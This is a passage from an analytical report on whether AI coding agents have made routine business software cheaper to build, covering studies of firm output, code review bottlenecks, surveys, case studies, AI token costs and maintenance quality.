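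Use did not grow with supply. The total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first three months were flat for Apple and Google Play and falling for Chrome, where the decline had started earlier. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 per cent. Either the extra apps are worse or people have limited attention to give, and these records are not enough to tell which.

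Demirer and colleagues conclude that consumers aren't getting apps that suit them better, because a larger share of new apps go unnoticed, but this seems too strong. If new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, the number reaching that mark would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200.

Popularity is the wrong measure of a business tool's value, since a purchase-request app with only 40 users could be well worth having. The app store data are more useful as a sign that publishing a first version has become easier, at least for the simple programs that fill these stores. They don't show how many hours went into each app, or how many of the new publishers had never made one before.

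### What firms' own records show

Public GitHub activity mixes paid work with hobbies and experiments. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), by two Harvard economists, uses data from Jellyfish's customers that are closer to the records a manager would look at. The data cover 718 firms, 700,000 workers and about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code, project tickets and calendar meetings.

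The study compares firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late or not at all. This method works only if the timing of adoption is unrelated to how fast a firm's output would have grown anyway. The study argues that it is unrelated, because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others for reasons that have nothing to do with growth. This is plausible but not certain. A bank probably takes longer than a start-up to approve a tool, and their output may grow at different rates for other reasons.

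| Measure | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12% more, not clearly different from zero | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more, not clearly different from zero | 23% more |
| Completed work items | Small rise, not clearly different from zero | Small rise, not clearly different from zero |

Data on completed work come from Jira, a program in which teams log their tasks. An issue is a single piece of work, which a team resolves when the code goes live, and an epic is a whole project or feature. Chen and Stratton found no clear increase in resolved issues or completed epics after firms adopted agents, and their data rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent.

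The count would miss growth in output if each issue had become bigger. To check, they trained a model to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve an issue, and found no change in the average predicted time.

Employment didn't change detectably either. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in a firm's total staff and of more than 13.8 per cent in its engineers, so firms may still have cut a meaningful share of their engineers.

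### The review bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code and finished work to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more of the submitted changes needed revising, and reviewers left more comments. AI therefore gives reviewers more code to check, and that code needs more attention.

This can hold back a whole team. Suppose a team submits 20 pull requests a week and its reviewers have time for 22. Agents then raise submissions by 23 per cent, to about 25. Reviewers still finish only 22, so completed work rises by 10 per cent and the queue grows by about three a week. If each review also takes longer, the team may finish no more than before.

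Firms can remove this limit by reviewing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company whose managers set a target of doubling output with AI. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and kept rising with experience, reaching 1.5 times the earlier level. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. Automated review soon covered more of them than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not have to undo or fix changes more often afterwards. However, developers chose when and how much to use AI, so AI may not explain the whole increase, and merged pull requests measure changes added to the shared code, not finished features.

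Jellyfish, writing about an earlier version of Chen and Stratton's research, suggests other reasons why features shipped didn't rise. Engineers may spend the time they save on extra testing or on tidying old code, and cautious firms may use AI for bug backlogs and maintenance before they trust it with important features. Clearing a backlog would raise the number of resolved issues, though, so the second reason might explain why epics didn't rise but not why issues didn't. Extra testing is consistent with both results, and it could reduce later costs without raising either count.

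### Why the estimates differ so much

The GitHub study found that the two kinds of agent together raised pull requests by 137 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in Jellyfish's firms. The main reason for the gap is probably who counts as an adopter. Demirer and colleagues follow individuals from the day they start using a tool. Chen and Stratton follow whole firms from the day the firm adopts it, including engineers who never open it, and they say this is the likely reason their figures are lower. If one engineer in six used agents and gained 137 per cent while the others gained nothing, the firm's total would rise by 23 per cent. One in six seems low for firms that had bought agents by 2026, so uneven use probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

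Some of the rest comes from the averaging described above. A firm's total depends mostly on its busy engineers, who gain the least in percentage terms, while the GitHub average gives occasional users equal weight. People at work also have less freedom than people with side projects, who can start and publish something new without asking anyone.

Studies that measure output by project or company rather than by person give results in between. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that agents raised commits by 28 to 38 per cent across 441 repositories. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of users of the code editor Cursor and found that organisations merged 39 per cent more pull requests after its coding agent became the default mode. Sarkar compared organisations that used Cursor before the agent came out with others that didn't use Cursor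 during the period, according to Schulz's summary on Cursor's site, *The productivity impact of coding agents*.

Organisations in Sarkar's comparison already had Cursor's autocomplete, so the 39 per cent measures what the agent added. The pull requests didn't get smaller, which suggests people weren't just splitting the same work into more pieces, and the share that developers later reversed didn't change significantly. But firms that chose Cursor early may have been growing faster for other reasons. Experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code than junior ones did, perhaps because they are better at describing a task or judging the result. If so, a finance manager using an app builder can't expect the same gain.

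Estimates of how much more code people write vary widely, but the estimates for finished work are much closer together. Releases rose by 20 per cent in the GitHub study when developers added an agent, and completed work items rose by at most 12 per cent in the firms. Finished work matters more than the amount of code for the cost of an application.

### Estimating the hours in the code

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tried to estimate how many hours of work developers' output represents. For each pull request merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the same work without AI. It took the median answer and added up the hours for each contributor on each day.

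Among the 41 core contributors, the share of working days with more than 24 hours of estimated work rose from 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 8 per cent a year later. No one could do that much by hand in a day. The starting figure is based on only 101 days, about two of which exceeded 24 hours, and the share fell to about 1 per cent before rising in 2026. Even in the latest quarter, three in four working days had less than 12 hours of estimated work.

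The estimates are rough. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest, so some of the "24-hour" days may contain 12 hours of work. Epoch AI also describes its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. For example, an agent might take half an hour to add an elaborate reporting screen to the purchase tool, when a programmer would have needed 20 hours. The firm would not have paid for 20 hours of work, so it has not saved that time, but it has gained a screen worth somewhat more than half an hour of work.

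The Codex team is also very unlike a typical business. Its members build the tool they use, and they work on a demanding program that they know well. A purchase tool is much easier for an agent to write, but the person asking for it is usually much worse at directing the agent.

### What this implies for a purchase tool

The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues doesn't cover internal business software, as they acknowledge. Its data come from public projects, and a firm would normally keep its purchase tool private. The researchers did check private activity for agents that work alone, and found that the public records include 24 per cent of the users and 73 per cent of those users' activity. The records therefore give a fair picture of how the users they include work with agents. They can't show whether an agent helps as much with a firm's approval rules as with an open-source library.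 A private tool also may never have a formal release, because the programmer just updates the copy on the server.

Jellyfish's customers build private software, so Chen and Stratton's study is the better guide to ordinary firms. But these firms have engineering teams large enough to need software for tracking them, and their programmers submit changes to systems that many people share. One person who builds a small tool for 40 colleagues doesn't have to wait for a reviewer. Checking the tool still takes time, but it may take much less than in a large team, and a firm may decide that a leave-request form needs very little checking.

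Counts of work items can also miss a change in what people attempt. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a study with Sarkar of developers at 500 companies using Cursor, which found that better models led people to use AI more. Demirer and colleagues report from the same research that weekly messages to Cursor's agent were 44 per cent higher after the strong models of late 2025 arrived, and that more of the increase went to complex tasks. If firms used agents for harder features, the predicted time per issue in Jira should have risen, and it didn't. But that check covers only logged work. A small tool that an accountant builds has no ticket, so the tool would be missing from the firm's output and the accountant's hours from the cost.

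Neither study measures cost, but their results allow a rough estimate. If a team spends the same as before and finishes 12 per cent more, each item costs about 11 per cent less. Halving the cost would require twice as much finished work for the same money. In the GitHub study, commits and pull requests more than doubled, but releases rose by about 30 per cent, which would cut the cost per release by 23 per cent if hours stayed the same. The study has no data on hours, and people who enjoy a new tool may work longer.

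The firms in Jellyfish's data could also have cut costs by employing fewer engineers. If finished work had risen by 12 per cent and the number of engineers had fallen by 13.8 per cent, the largest changes the data allow, engineering labour per item would have fallen by 23 per cent, before AI charges. Both extremes are unlikely to have occurred together, so the average saving in these firms was probably well under half.

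These averages cover all the engineers' work, so the cost of simple database applications could have halved without the averages showing it. If such applications made up a tenth of a firm's work and their cost halved while nothing else changed, the firm's total cost would fall by 5 per cent, which is well within the range the data allow.

The records also stop in early 2026, when the effect of agents was growing. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits was fairly steady through the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Demirer and colleagues attribute the rise more to the better model than to practice, because the developers were the same people throughout. Vibe Code Bench scores for building whole applications have risen a great deal since March, so the 12 per cent ceiling could already be out of date, especially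 in firms that have found a quicker way to review what agents write.

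## Surveys, company accounts and AI bills

Activity records don't show what a finished application cost, but the people who build and pay for software sometimes report it. Their accounts include the largest claimed savings, around 90 per cent, but most of these figures are the builders' own estimates. Bills for AI tools are better documented, and for a few very heavy users they already exceed a salary.

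### The 90 per cent claim

In December 2025 Martin Alderson, who has built software for nearly 20 years, published an essay asking whether the cost of building it had just dropped by 90 per cent. His example is an internal tool for managing "widgets", a routine business application. Before agents, a small team would have spent about a month setting up automatic testing and deployment, writing the code that reads and writes the database, and building many CRUD pages and perhaps some dashboards. Alderson thinks an agent can now do nearly all of this in a few hours. For a fairly complex tool of his own, Claude Code wrote more than 300 tests in a few hours, work he says would have taken days by hand.

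Alderson accepts that coding is often only a fraction of the time a project takes, which limits what faster coding alone can save. He has a good reply, and it is the strongest part of his argument. Each extra person on a project adds meetings, tickets, reviews and waiting, so if agents let one or two people replace a team, most of that overhead disappears along with the coding work.

He never calculates the 90 per cent figure, which matches only a made-up agency quote that falls from $50,000 to $5,000. He also says a month's project now takes a week, which is about 75 per cent less time. Both claims can be true if the team shrinks too. At $75 an hour, $50,000 pays four people for about a month, and $5,000 pays one person for a little over a week and a half. The project then takes about 40 per cent as long with a quarter of the people, so most of the tenfold drop in cost comes from the smaller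 team.

Before AI, however, a firm could also have had one programmer build a simple tool, without team meetings. In the worked example of a lone programmer, the agent saved 53 per cent of the total. Alderson also assumes that someone has already done part of the data modelling (deciding what tables and fields the tool needs), and that thinking takes about as long as before. So the 90 per cent figure at best describes building a first version, compared with using a team, when some of the specifying is already done.

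In *Has the cost of building software just dropped 90%?*, the discussion of the essay on the forum Hacker News, readers objected that the essay ignores maintenance and that a 90 per cent drop should have produced a flood of cheap software. The second objection looks weaker now, because the number of new iPhone and iPad apps had roughly doubled by April 2026, although few people used the extra ones. One reader also doubted that all 300 tests were any good, since an agent can easily write tests that pass without checking much.

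Alderson expects cheaply built software to replace the hundreds of Excel sheets firms use to track important processes. One commenter asked who would be better off, since the people who understand the work can change a spreadsheet themselves. Another replied that large spreadsheets are very hard to get right. Both points are fair, and they matter because a firm that replaces a working spreadsheet has to pay for software where it paid almost nothing before.

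Yevgeniy Brikman (2026) accepts that writing your own software with AI is sometimes cheaper and faster than buying it, but not where the hard part is maturity or maintenance. He names data storage, finance and security as areas where errors are exceptionally expensive. A purchase tool involves all three, though usually with less at stake than at a bank. Shore argues in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* that someone who writes code three times as fast needs to cut the upkeep for a given amount of code to a third, or the extra upkeep will eventually use up the time saved.

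Alderson disputes the view that agents help only with new projects, saying they make old code much easier to understand. He would rather inherit code from a good engineer with an agent than from a questionable contractor who left three years ago and wrote no tests. But the two developers differ in skill as well as in whether they used AI.

### METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. They estimated AI's effect on their speed (how much longer their recent tasks would have taken without it) and on the value of their work (how much more they had produced that they, their team or their managers would find valuable).

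In METR's survey, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 3 times as fast. METR also asked about the value of their work in three differently worded questions, such as how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and expected this to rise to 2.5 by March 2027.

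If pay stays the same, someone who produces 3 times as much costs 67 per cent less per unit of work. The saving is 50 per cent at 2 times and 29 per cent at 1.4 times. So even if the answers are accurate, whether they imply that AI has halved the cost of these people's work depends on which question was asked. None of the questions was about routine business applications.

METR has several reasons to doubt the size of the answers:

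- The sample came from GitHub, university directories, social media and METR's own contacts. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI.
- METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. They may know more about how people overestimate AI, or they may be overcorrecting, or their work may simply be different.
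- Seven people gave answers of 10 times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more, thought one had gained in speed or quantity more than in value, and couldn't judge the other two.
- Two of the value questions should have given nearly the same answer but did not.

The 1.3 times that people remember from March 2025 is close to what the developers in METR's first trial expected from AI at that time, when it actually slowed them down. This gives some reason to doubt the survey answers, but it doesn't show that the 2026 answers are wrong by the same amount. Tools have improved a great deal, and METR considers the averages plausible.

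The median participant said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the value of an employee's extra output, and partly because some participants named sums larger than their estimated salary.

Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) reported similarly positive results from a smaller survey in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*. In May 2025 they surveyed 57 people at one technology company, 30 per cent of them in finance and operations, and 88 per cent thought AI made them more productive. Of the 45 or so who gave a number, all but one put the gain at 25 per cent or more. These are also beliefs rather than measured gains, and people who dislike the tools have less reason to answer a survey about them.

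### Why faster work can be worth less

METR's respondents reported a larger gain in speed than in value, and an example shows why. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The other 36 hours go as usual. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the researcher seems to be 3.9 times as fast. But the researcher would not have built the website without AI, and it has added little to the research.

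METR (2026) describes this more formally with two lists of tasks: those a person would do without AI, and those the same person would choose with AI. For example, an engineer might spend 4 hours a day writing documents and 4 hours on pull requests that take an hour each. AI halves the time per pull request but doesn't speed up the documents.

1. Old tasks: 4 documents and 4 pull requests used to take 8 hours and now take 6. The gain is 8/6, or 33 per cent.
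2. New tasks: the engineer still splits the day evenly and now finishes 4 documents and 8 pull requests. These would have taken 12 hours without AI and take 8, so the gain is 50 per cent.
3. Value: the true gain is somewhere between the two. How far it is from either depends on how well extra pull requests make up for having no more documents. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by 41 per cent.

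The gap widens as AI gets better at one kind of work. If the time needed for a pull request falls from 5 hours to 1, the three gains are 67, 200 and 124 per cent. The ordering depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task and choosing sensibly, which the trials give some reason to doubt.

METR calls the extreme case a "Cadillac task", one that a person does only because AI has made it quick. METR (2026) lists one possible explanation for a large rise in code written at Anthropic: staff may have been writing low-stakes code more than 20 times as fast, but that code was worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as normal code. METR has not measured this. At exactly 20 times the speed, an hour of such work would produce between the same value as usual and four times as much.

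In an earlier analysis of records from coding agents, METR (2026) gave two further reasons why a tenfold time saving doesn't create tenfold value. People use AI on the tasks where they expect it to help, so the records leave out the rest of their work. The time-saving estimates also assume an experienced engineer doing the task by hand, whereas people mostly do work they specialise in and are quicker at.

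The same reasoning applies to routine business software, where the saving depends on whether the firm would have bought the application anyway. In the earlier example, a small application cost $9,000 without an agent and $4,222 with one. A firm that would have paid $9,000 saves $4,778. If the application is worth only $5,000 to the firm, it would not have been built before, and the firm gains $778. Both firms pay the same bill for the same application, so an article about either could truthfully say that it cost 53 per cent less than hiring a programmer.

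### One engineer instead of four

The most detailed company account comes from Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how one engineer with AI agents built a digital signature platform for people without an account at the bank. The bank had planned to use four engineers for six three-week sprints. The engineer delivered all five features in three sprints, in August and September 2025.

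One agent helped turn requirements into tasks, and another wrote detailed specifications after reading the project's nine code repositories. GitHub Copilot wrote the business rules and screens while the engineer checked each step. Devin, an agent that works alone, wrote the routine parts, such as connections to other systems. At the first review, the engineer accepted 90 per cent of the AI's code without structural changes. Testing after each feature was finished found one defect, an accessibility bug, and the bank found none after release.

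The planned cost was R$492,000 (Brazilian reais). Staffing cost R$60,000 and AI tools an estimated R$5,000 to R$7,000, so the total was about 86 per cent below plan. That is far past the threshold for "substantially cheaper". The software had passed the bank's acceptance checks, so the figure is close to a cost per accepted application.

The saving is measured against a plan, which may have allowed more time than the work needed. The plan was four engineers for 18 weeks, or 72 engineer-weeks, and one engineer did the work in 9 weeks, which is 87.5 per cent less. Almost all of the saving therefore comes from using fewer engineer-weeks. The bank's old team had usually delivered four or five features in four sprints, so it would probably have needed four or five sprints for these five features, rather than the planned six. Measured against that pace, the engineer used 81 to 85 per cent fewer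 engineer-weeks, though features differ in size and the old projects may have been harder.

The R$60,000 probably also leaves out the accessibility specialist who approved each feature and the people who did the final checks, because it works out at nearly the same amount per engineer-week as the plan. Vilas Boas and colleagues say they did not audit the cost of configuring the agents, the infrastructure or the start-up time. The engineer who did the work was one of the researchers. Nobody tried giving the project to one engineer without AI, so the effect of the agents can't be separated from the effect of having no team to coordinate. The researchers attribute much of the speed to not having to coordinate a team.

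One of the paper's productivity figures is unreliable. It reports that the effort per "business complexity point", the bank's measure of project size, fell from 8.93 hours to 2.2 and calls this a 51 per cent cut, but it is a 75 per cent cut. At 2.2 hours per point, the project's 890 points would have taken one person 218 hours a week, and a week has only 168. Elsewhere the paper gives 2.2 points per hour, which is possible. The cost figures don't depend on this number.

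The engineer had eight years' experience, four of them in the bank's own systems, and could tell when the AI was wrong. Undocumented behaviour in old systems was the most common cause of rework. Vilas Boas and colleagues don't recommend one-person teams as the norm, because the project stops if that person leaves. They suggest two engineers and a part-time product specialist, but haven't tested this. If two engineers took the same nine weeks, they would cost about R$130,000 including AI tools, a saving of nearly three quarters, not counting the specialist's pay.

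### Quotes, subscriptions and small apps

Other accounts give much less detail. gu-log's *A Former Software CEO's Confession* (2026), a blog's retelling, describes how Paul Ford, who used to run a software company, now uses a $200-a-month subscription to do the kind of project he once quoted at $350,000. Ford calls the AI's output "flawed, but credible". The $350,000 price included other people's wages, the company's overheads and its profit, while the $200 leaves out Ford's time and his experience of what clients need. The comparison shows that someone with his skills can now make a good deal alone, but not that the saving is more than 99 per cent.

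Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor in technology companies, spent a little under $5 building an Android app in a programming language he didn't know. The app listens to his voice, picks out tasks and sends them to the work-tracking service Asana. He wanted the app and couldn't have written it himself, but he hadn't looked for an existing one and there's no sign that he would have paid a programmer, so there is no other price to compare the $5 with.

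| Case | Cost given | Compared with | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alderson | $5,000 | An imagined $50,000 quote | Maintenance, some of the data modelling |
| Vilas Boas and colleagues | About R$66,000 | A plan of R$492,000 | Agent set-up, probably reviewers |
| Ford, in gu-log | $200 a month | Ford's old $350,000 quote | Ford's own time |
| Tunguz | Under $5 | Nothing | Tunguz's time |

Companies that sell AI app builders have an interest in showing that customers are cancelling subscriptions and building replacements. A survey of their own customers covers only people who already chose to build. A count of cancelled subscriptions also leaves out the hours staff spend building and maintaining the replacements, work that the subscription fees used to cover. Such figures can show that firms are trying to replace subscriptions, but not that they save money.

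### What firms pay for AI

All of these accounts treat the AI itself as nearly free, which is about right for ordinary use. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, cites Anthropic's figures that Claude Code costs companies about $13 per developer for each day of use, or $150 to $250 a month. That is around 2 per cent of salary for a developer who earns $10,000 a month.

Some firms pay much more. In a survey by the research company Gartner, which El-Ramly also cites, nearly a quarter of technology leaders said they spent $200 to $500 a month per developer on AI coding, and about 6 per cent spent more than $2,000. Under a subscription with a fixed fee per person, heavy use costs the firm nothing extra, but many sellers now charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes.

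Agents use a lot of tokens because a single task can take 5 to 30 calls to the model, and each call resends the earlier conversation and code. The same agent can use up to 30 times as many tokens in one run of a task as in another run of the same task, so a firm can't easily predict the bill. Using more tokens doesn't reliably improve the results.

Gartner (2026) predicted in June that by 2028 AI coding will cost more than the average developer's salary. Gartner, which sells advice on controlling such costs, expects light users to become heavy ones and model prices to rise as AI companies try to make a profit. The announcement doesn't include a method or a salary figure, and developers in some countries earn several times as much as in others. For a salary of $10,000 a month, typical monthly spending of $150 to $250 per developer would have to grow 40 to 67 times. Firms already spending more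 than $2,000 would need less than a fivefold increase.

Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher already used more than $600 of computing a day to run agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, put the median at $2,400 a day, roughly four times the daily cost of a $75-an-hour programmer. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The rise fits the estimate in Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

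These figures are very weak evidence of what a purchase-request tool costs to build. They value the usage at list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay for its own models. The researchers work on some of the hardest problems in AI, and the company has good reason to see what happens when they use as much AI as they like. Most importantly, a bill per person measures how much that person asks the AI to do. A firm needs only one purchase-request tool, and $2,400 would pay for more than 100 attempts at building a benchmark application with the most expensive of the leading models.

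Bills can also rise while each application gets cheaper to build. By December, a model that cost a twentieth as much as March's best model had scored higher than it on Vibe Code Bench. If prices for a given result keep falling like this, Gartner's forecast will come true only if developers hand far more work to agents or use the most expensive models for everything. Gartner advises sending simple, frequent tasks to smaller models, and most of a CRUD application consists of such tasks.

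A firm that spends heavily on AI needs much more output to justify it. If a developer's AI bill equals their salary, the firm pays twice as much per developer, so output has to double to keep the cost of each application the same and quadruple to halve it. With a bill of $250 on a $10,000 salary, output has to rise by only 2.5 per cent to break even and slightly more than double to halve the cost.

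### Estimating the cost of work by agents

El-Ramly's ACEM, short for Agentic Cost Estimation Model, puts these parts together. It adds three costs:

total cost = AI tokens + human oversight + infrastructure

Human oversight covers reviewing, approving, correcting and redoing the agent's work. Infrastructure is the computing that the agents and their tools run on. The token cost of each task starts with the tokens it needs multiplied by their price, with separate prices for what the model reads and writes. Two corrections then raise it. The revision factor covers rejected work:

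revision factor = 1 + (share of results rejected × extra runs per rejection)

The context factor covers the earlier conversation that the agent has to read again, which grows as the job goes on.

Suppose the purchase tool consists of 20 tasks, and the tokens for each cost $1 before corrections. If people or automatic checks reject 30 per cent of the results and each rejection takes two more runs, the revision factor is 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6. With a context factor of 1.5, each task costs $2.40 in tokens, and all 20 cost $48. If a person spends half an hour directing and checking each task, plus 20 minutes on each of the six rejections, the work takes 12 hours and costs $900 at $75 an hour. With $20 for infrastructure, the total is $968, of which AI tokens are 5 per cent.

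Doubling the price of tokens would add $48. Doubling the share of rejected results would raise the revision factor to 2.2, adding $18 in tokens and two hours of a person's time, worth $150. In this example, the cost of a bad result is mostly the time somebody spends noticing it and explaining what to fix. With an agent that runs for days on hard problems and needs little checking, tokens could easily cost more than the person's time, and El-Ramly deliberately doesn't assume that either cost is larger.

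The model can also start from function points, multiplying them by an average number of tokens per point. That would give a forecast for the 54-point purchase tool before anyone builds it, but nobody has measured the average yet. El-Ramly leaves the model's constants, 30 in the full version, for each firm to fill in from its own projects, and has not tested the model against real costs. There is a little more evidence for the human side. Alaswad and colleagues, whose study El-Ramly summarises, followed 22 developers through 110 tasks with AI and found that effort depended more on checking and correcting the AI's work than on the size of the task.

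ACEM's list of human work doesn't include finding out who approves an order when the manager is away, or maintaining the tool after it goes live. A firm using the model to compare an agent with a programmer or a subscription would have to add both tasks.

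## Defects, security and maintenance after release

El-Ramly's model leaves out maintenance, which can easily cost more than the build. In the invented purchase-tool example, the version built with a framework cost $10,000 to build and another $13,800 in maintenance and hosting over three years. If an agent's code is harder to maintain, software that is cheap to build could still be expensive overall.

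### How much of the cost comes after release

Writers on software usually put maintenance at 60 to 80 per cent of lifetime cost. *SWE-CI* (2026), a test of how well agents maintain code, repeats that range and credits it to "classic literature", much of which is old. *Software Maintenance*, a University of Central Florida course page, traces "over 60%" to a 1976 estimate by Barry Boehm, a pioneer of software economics. For their 1978 paper *Characteristics of application software maintenance*, Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins surveyed 120 organisations and received 69 replies. They found that maintenance and enhancement took up much of programming groups' resources, and cited rough estimates as high as 75 to 80 per cent. According to DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance*, later writers keep repackaging a few early studies like this one.

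Estimates of maintenance's share of software work or spending published between 1979 and 2000 range from just over half to more than 90 per cent, but some measure staff time, some a yearly budget, and some what a system costs over its life. These measures can give very different results. For example, a firm that has stopped building new software spends its whole programming budget on maintenance, even if each program costs little to maintain. Minkiewicz writes in *Lessons Learned from the ISBSG Maintenance & Support Dataset* that the share is generally believed to be 65 to 85 per cent, and that very few studies have examined it.

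Not everyone accepts the high figures. The Shape of Code's *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017) claims a ratio that would put maintenance below half of the total cost. One reader objected that Photoshop, Microsoft Office and other successful products have clearly cost more to maintain than to develop. Both could be right, because programs abandoned after a year or two pull the average down, and few people write about those. A small internal tool might be abandoned early or end up costing more to maintain than to build.

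Maintenance also includes adding functions that users ask for later, according to GAO's *Software Operations and Maintenance*, guidance from the US government's audit office. Wood's *The 60/60 Rule*, an undated and thinly sourced article, puts maintenance at 60 per cent of lifetime cost on average, with a range of 40 to 80. It divides maintenance cost into 60 per cent for enhancements, 23 per cent for migration and 17 per cent for bug fixes. On those figures, bug fixes make up only about a tenth of lifetime cost. Most of the other maintenance is small-scale development, which agents might also make cheaper.

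### When dearer upkeep cancels a cheap build

Suppose upkeep makes up a share m of an application's lifetime cost, so building makes up 1 − m. If AI cuts the cost of building by a fraction b, it saves b(1 − m). A rise in upkeep of u adds um. The two cancel when

u = b(1 − m)/m

| Upkeep's share of lifetime cost (m) | Rise in upkeep that cancels a half-price build | Rise in upkeep that cancels a free build |
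|---|---|---|
| 30% | 117% | 233% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 33% | 67% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 25% |

If maintenance makes up 60 per cent of a system's lifetime cost, the traditional estimate, a one-third increase in maintenance costs would cancel the savings from halving the cost of building it. If the share is really 30 per cent, maintenance costs would have to more than double to do so.

Using the agent instead of the framework saved $2,800 on the purchase tool, and maintenance labour cost $12,000 over three years. A 23 per cent rise in that labour, a little over nine extra hours a year, would cancel the saving. Over five years, a 14 per cent rise would be enough. The recipe-site trial can't rule out a rise of this size, since its results are consistent with AI-assisted code taking about a fifth longer to change.

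If upkeep is 60 per cent of an application's lifetime cost, even free building would save only 40 per cent. Halving the lifetime cost would also require upkeep to fall by at least a sixth.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated adoption by each project's first Cursor settings file, matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones that never added such a file, and compared monthly changes in the two groups. They used SonarQube, which scans code without running it, to count duplicated lines and warnings about possible faults, and to measure "cognitive complexity", a score for how hard code is to follow.

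The gain in speed was large but brief. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, and made 55 per cent more commits. Commits were still up 14 per cent in the second month, but after that there was no clear gain in either measure. Over the whole period after adoption, commits were only 3 per cent higher on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

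The decline in quality lasted longer. Warnings rose by 30 per cent and complexity by 42 per cent, and both stayed high over the six months that He and colleagues plot. Duplicated lines rose by 7 per cent, but this increase was not clearly different from zero.

These are totals for each project, and bigger programs have more warnings. In a separate analysis that also allowed for growth and pace of work, Cursor projects had no more warnings than others, but their code was still more complex. The paper gives the extra complexity as 9 per cent in its results section and 25 per cent in its discussion, and the published estimate of 0.086 on a log scale corresponds to 9. So the evidence that Cursor's code was worse line for line is modest. The larger problem was the amount of code, because a firm has to maintain all of it, including the parts nobody needed.

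Hao He and colleagues also find that complexity and warnings slow later work, but not enough to explain why the gain in speed vanished. They estimate that complexity would have to rise by about 300 per cent to cancel the gain. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped using it. The Cursor settings file shows only that somebody tried the tool, and the speed gain did last in months when people were still editing that file, though people may also edit it more when they are busy.

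Agarwal and colleagues, from the same research group, then studied agents that submit their own pull requests. Commits rose by 36 per cent in the 401 projects with no earlier sign of an AI editor, but there was no clear gain in the 117 projects that already had one. Complexity rose by 35 per cent in the first group and 43 per cent in the second, and warnings rose by 18 and 19 per cent, although the 19 per cent figure is uncertain. Duplication barely changed. In the projects that already used AI, complexity had started to rise two months before the agents arrived, so the agents probably didn't cause all of the increase.

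### Faults in the changes themselves

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied individual changes instead of whole projects. They collected 302,600 commits from 6,299 fairly popular projects, each marked as the work of one of five AI tools, and scanned the code before and after each commit. They then checked whether each new issue was still in the latest version of the project.

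About 9 per cent of the commits introduced at least one issue. Nearly nine in ten of the 484,366 issues were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't break it. Another 6 per cent were likely errors, and 4.7 per cent were possible security flaws. One error, an undefined variable in the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, stayed in the code for 42 days before the maintainer fixed it.

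In these commits, AI tools removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about one and a half times as many security issues as they removed. Overall, 22.7 per cent of the issues they added remained in the latest version. The share was nearly the same for issues under three months old and those over nine months old, which suggests that developers fix or delete most of them early and leave the rest.

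Liu and colleagues checked 99 of the issues by hand and judged 86 per cent to be real. They did not compare the results with commits that people wrote without AI, so the study can't show whether AI is worse. A scanner also doesn't check whether the purchase tool serves its purpose, so it wouldn't detect that managers can approve their own orders.

### Adding to a program again and again

Business tools usually change after release. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 agents handle such changes by having them build programs and then extend their own code as new requirements arrived. The benchmark covered 36 programs and 196 steps. At each step the agent started a fresh session with only the new request and the existing code, and it never saw the tests.

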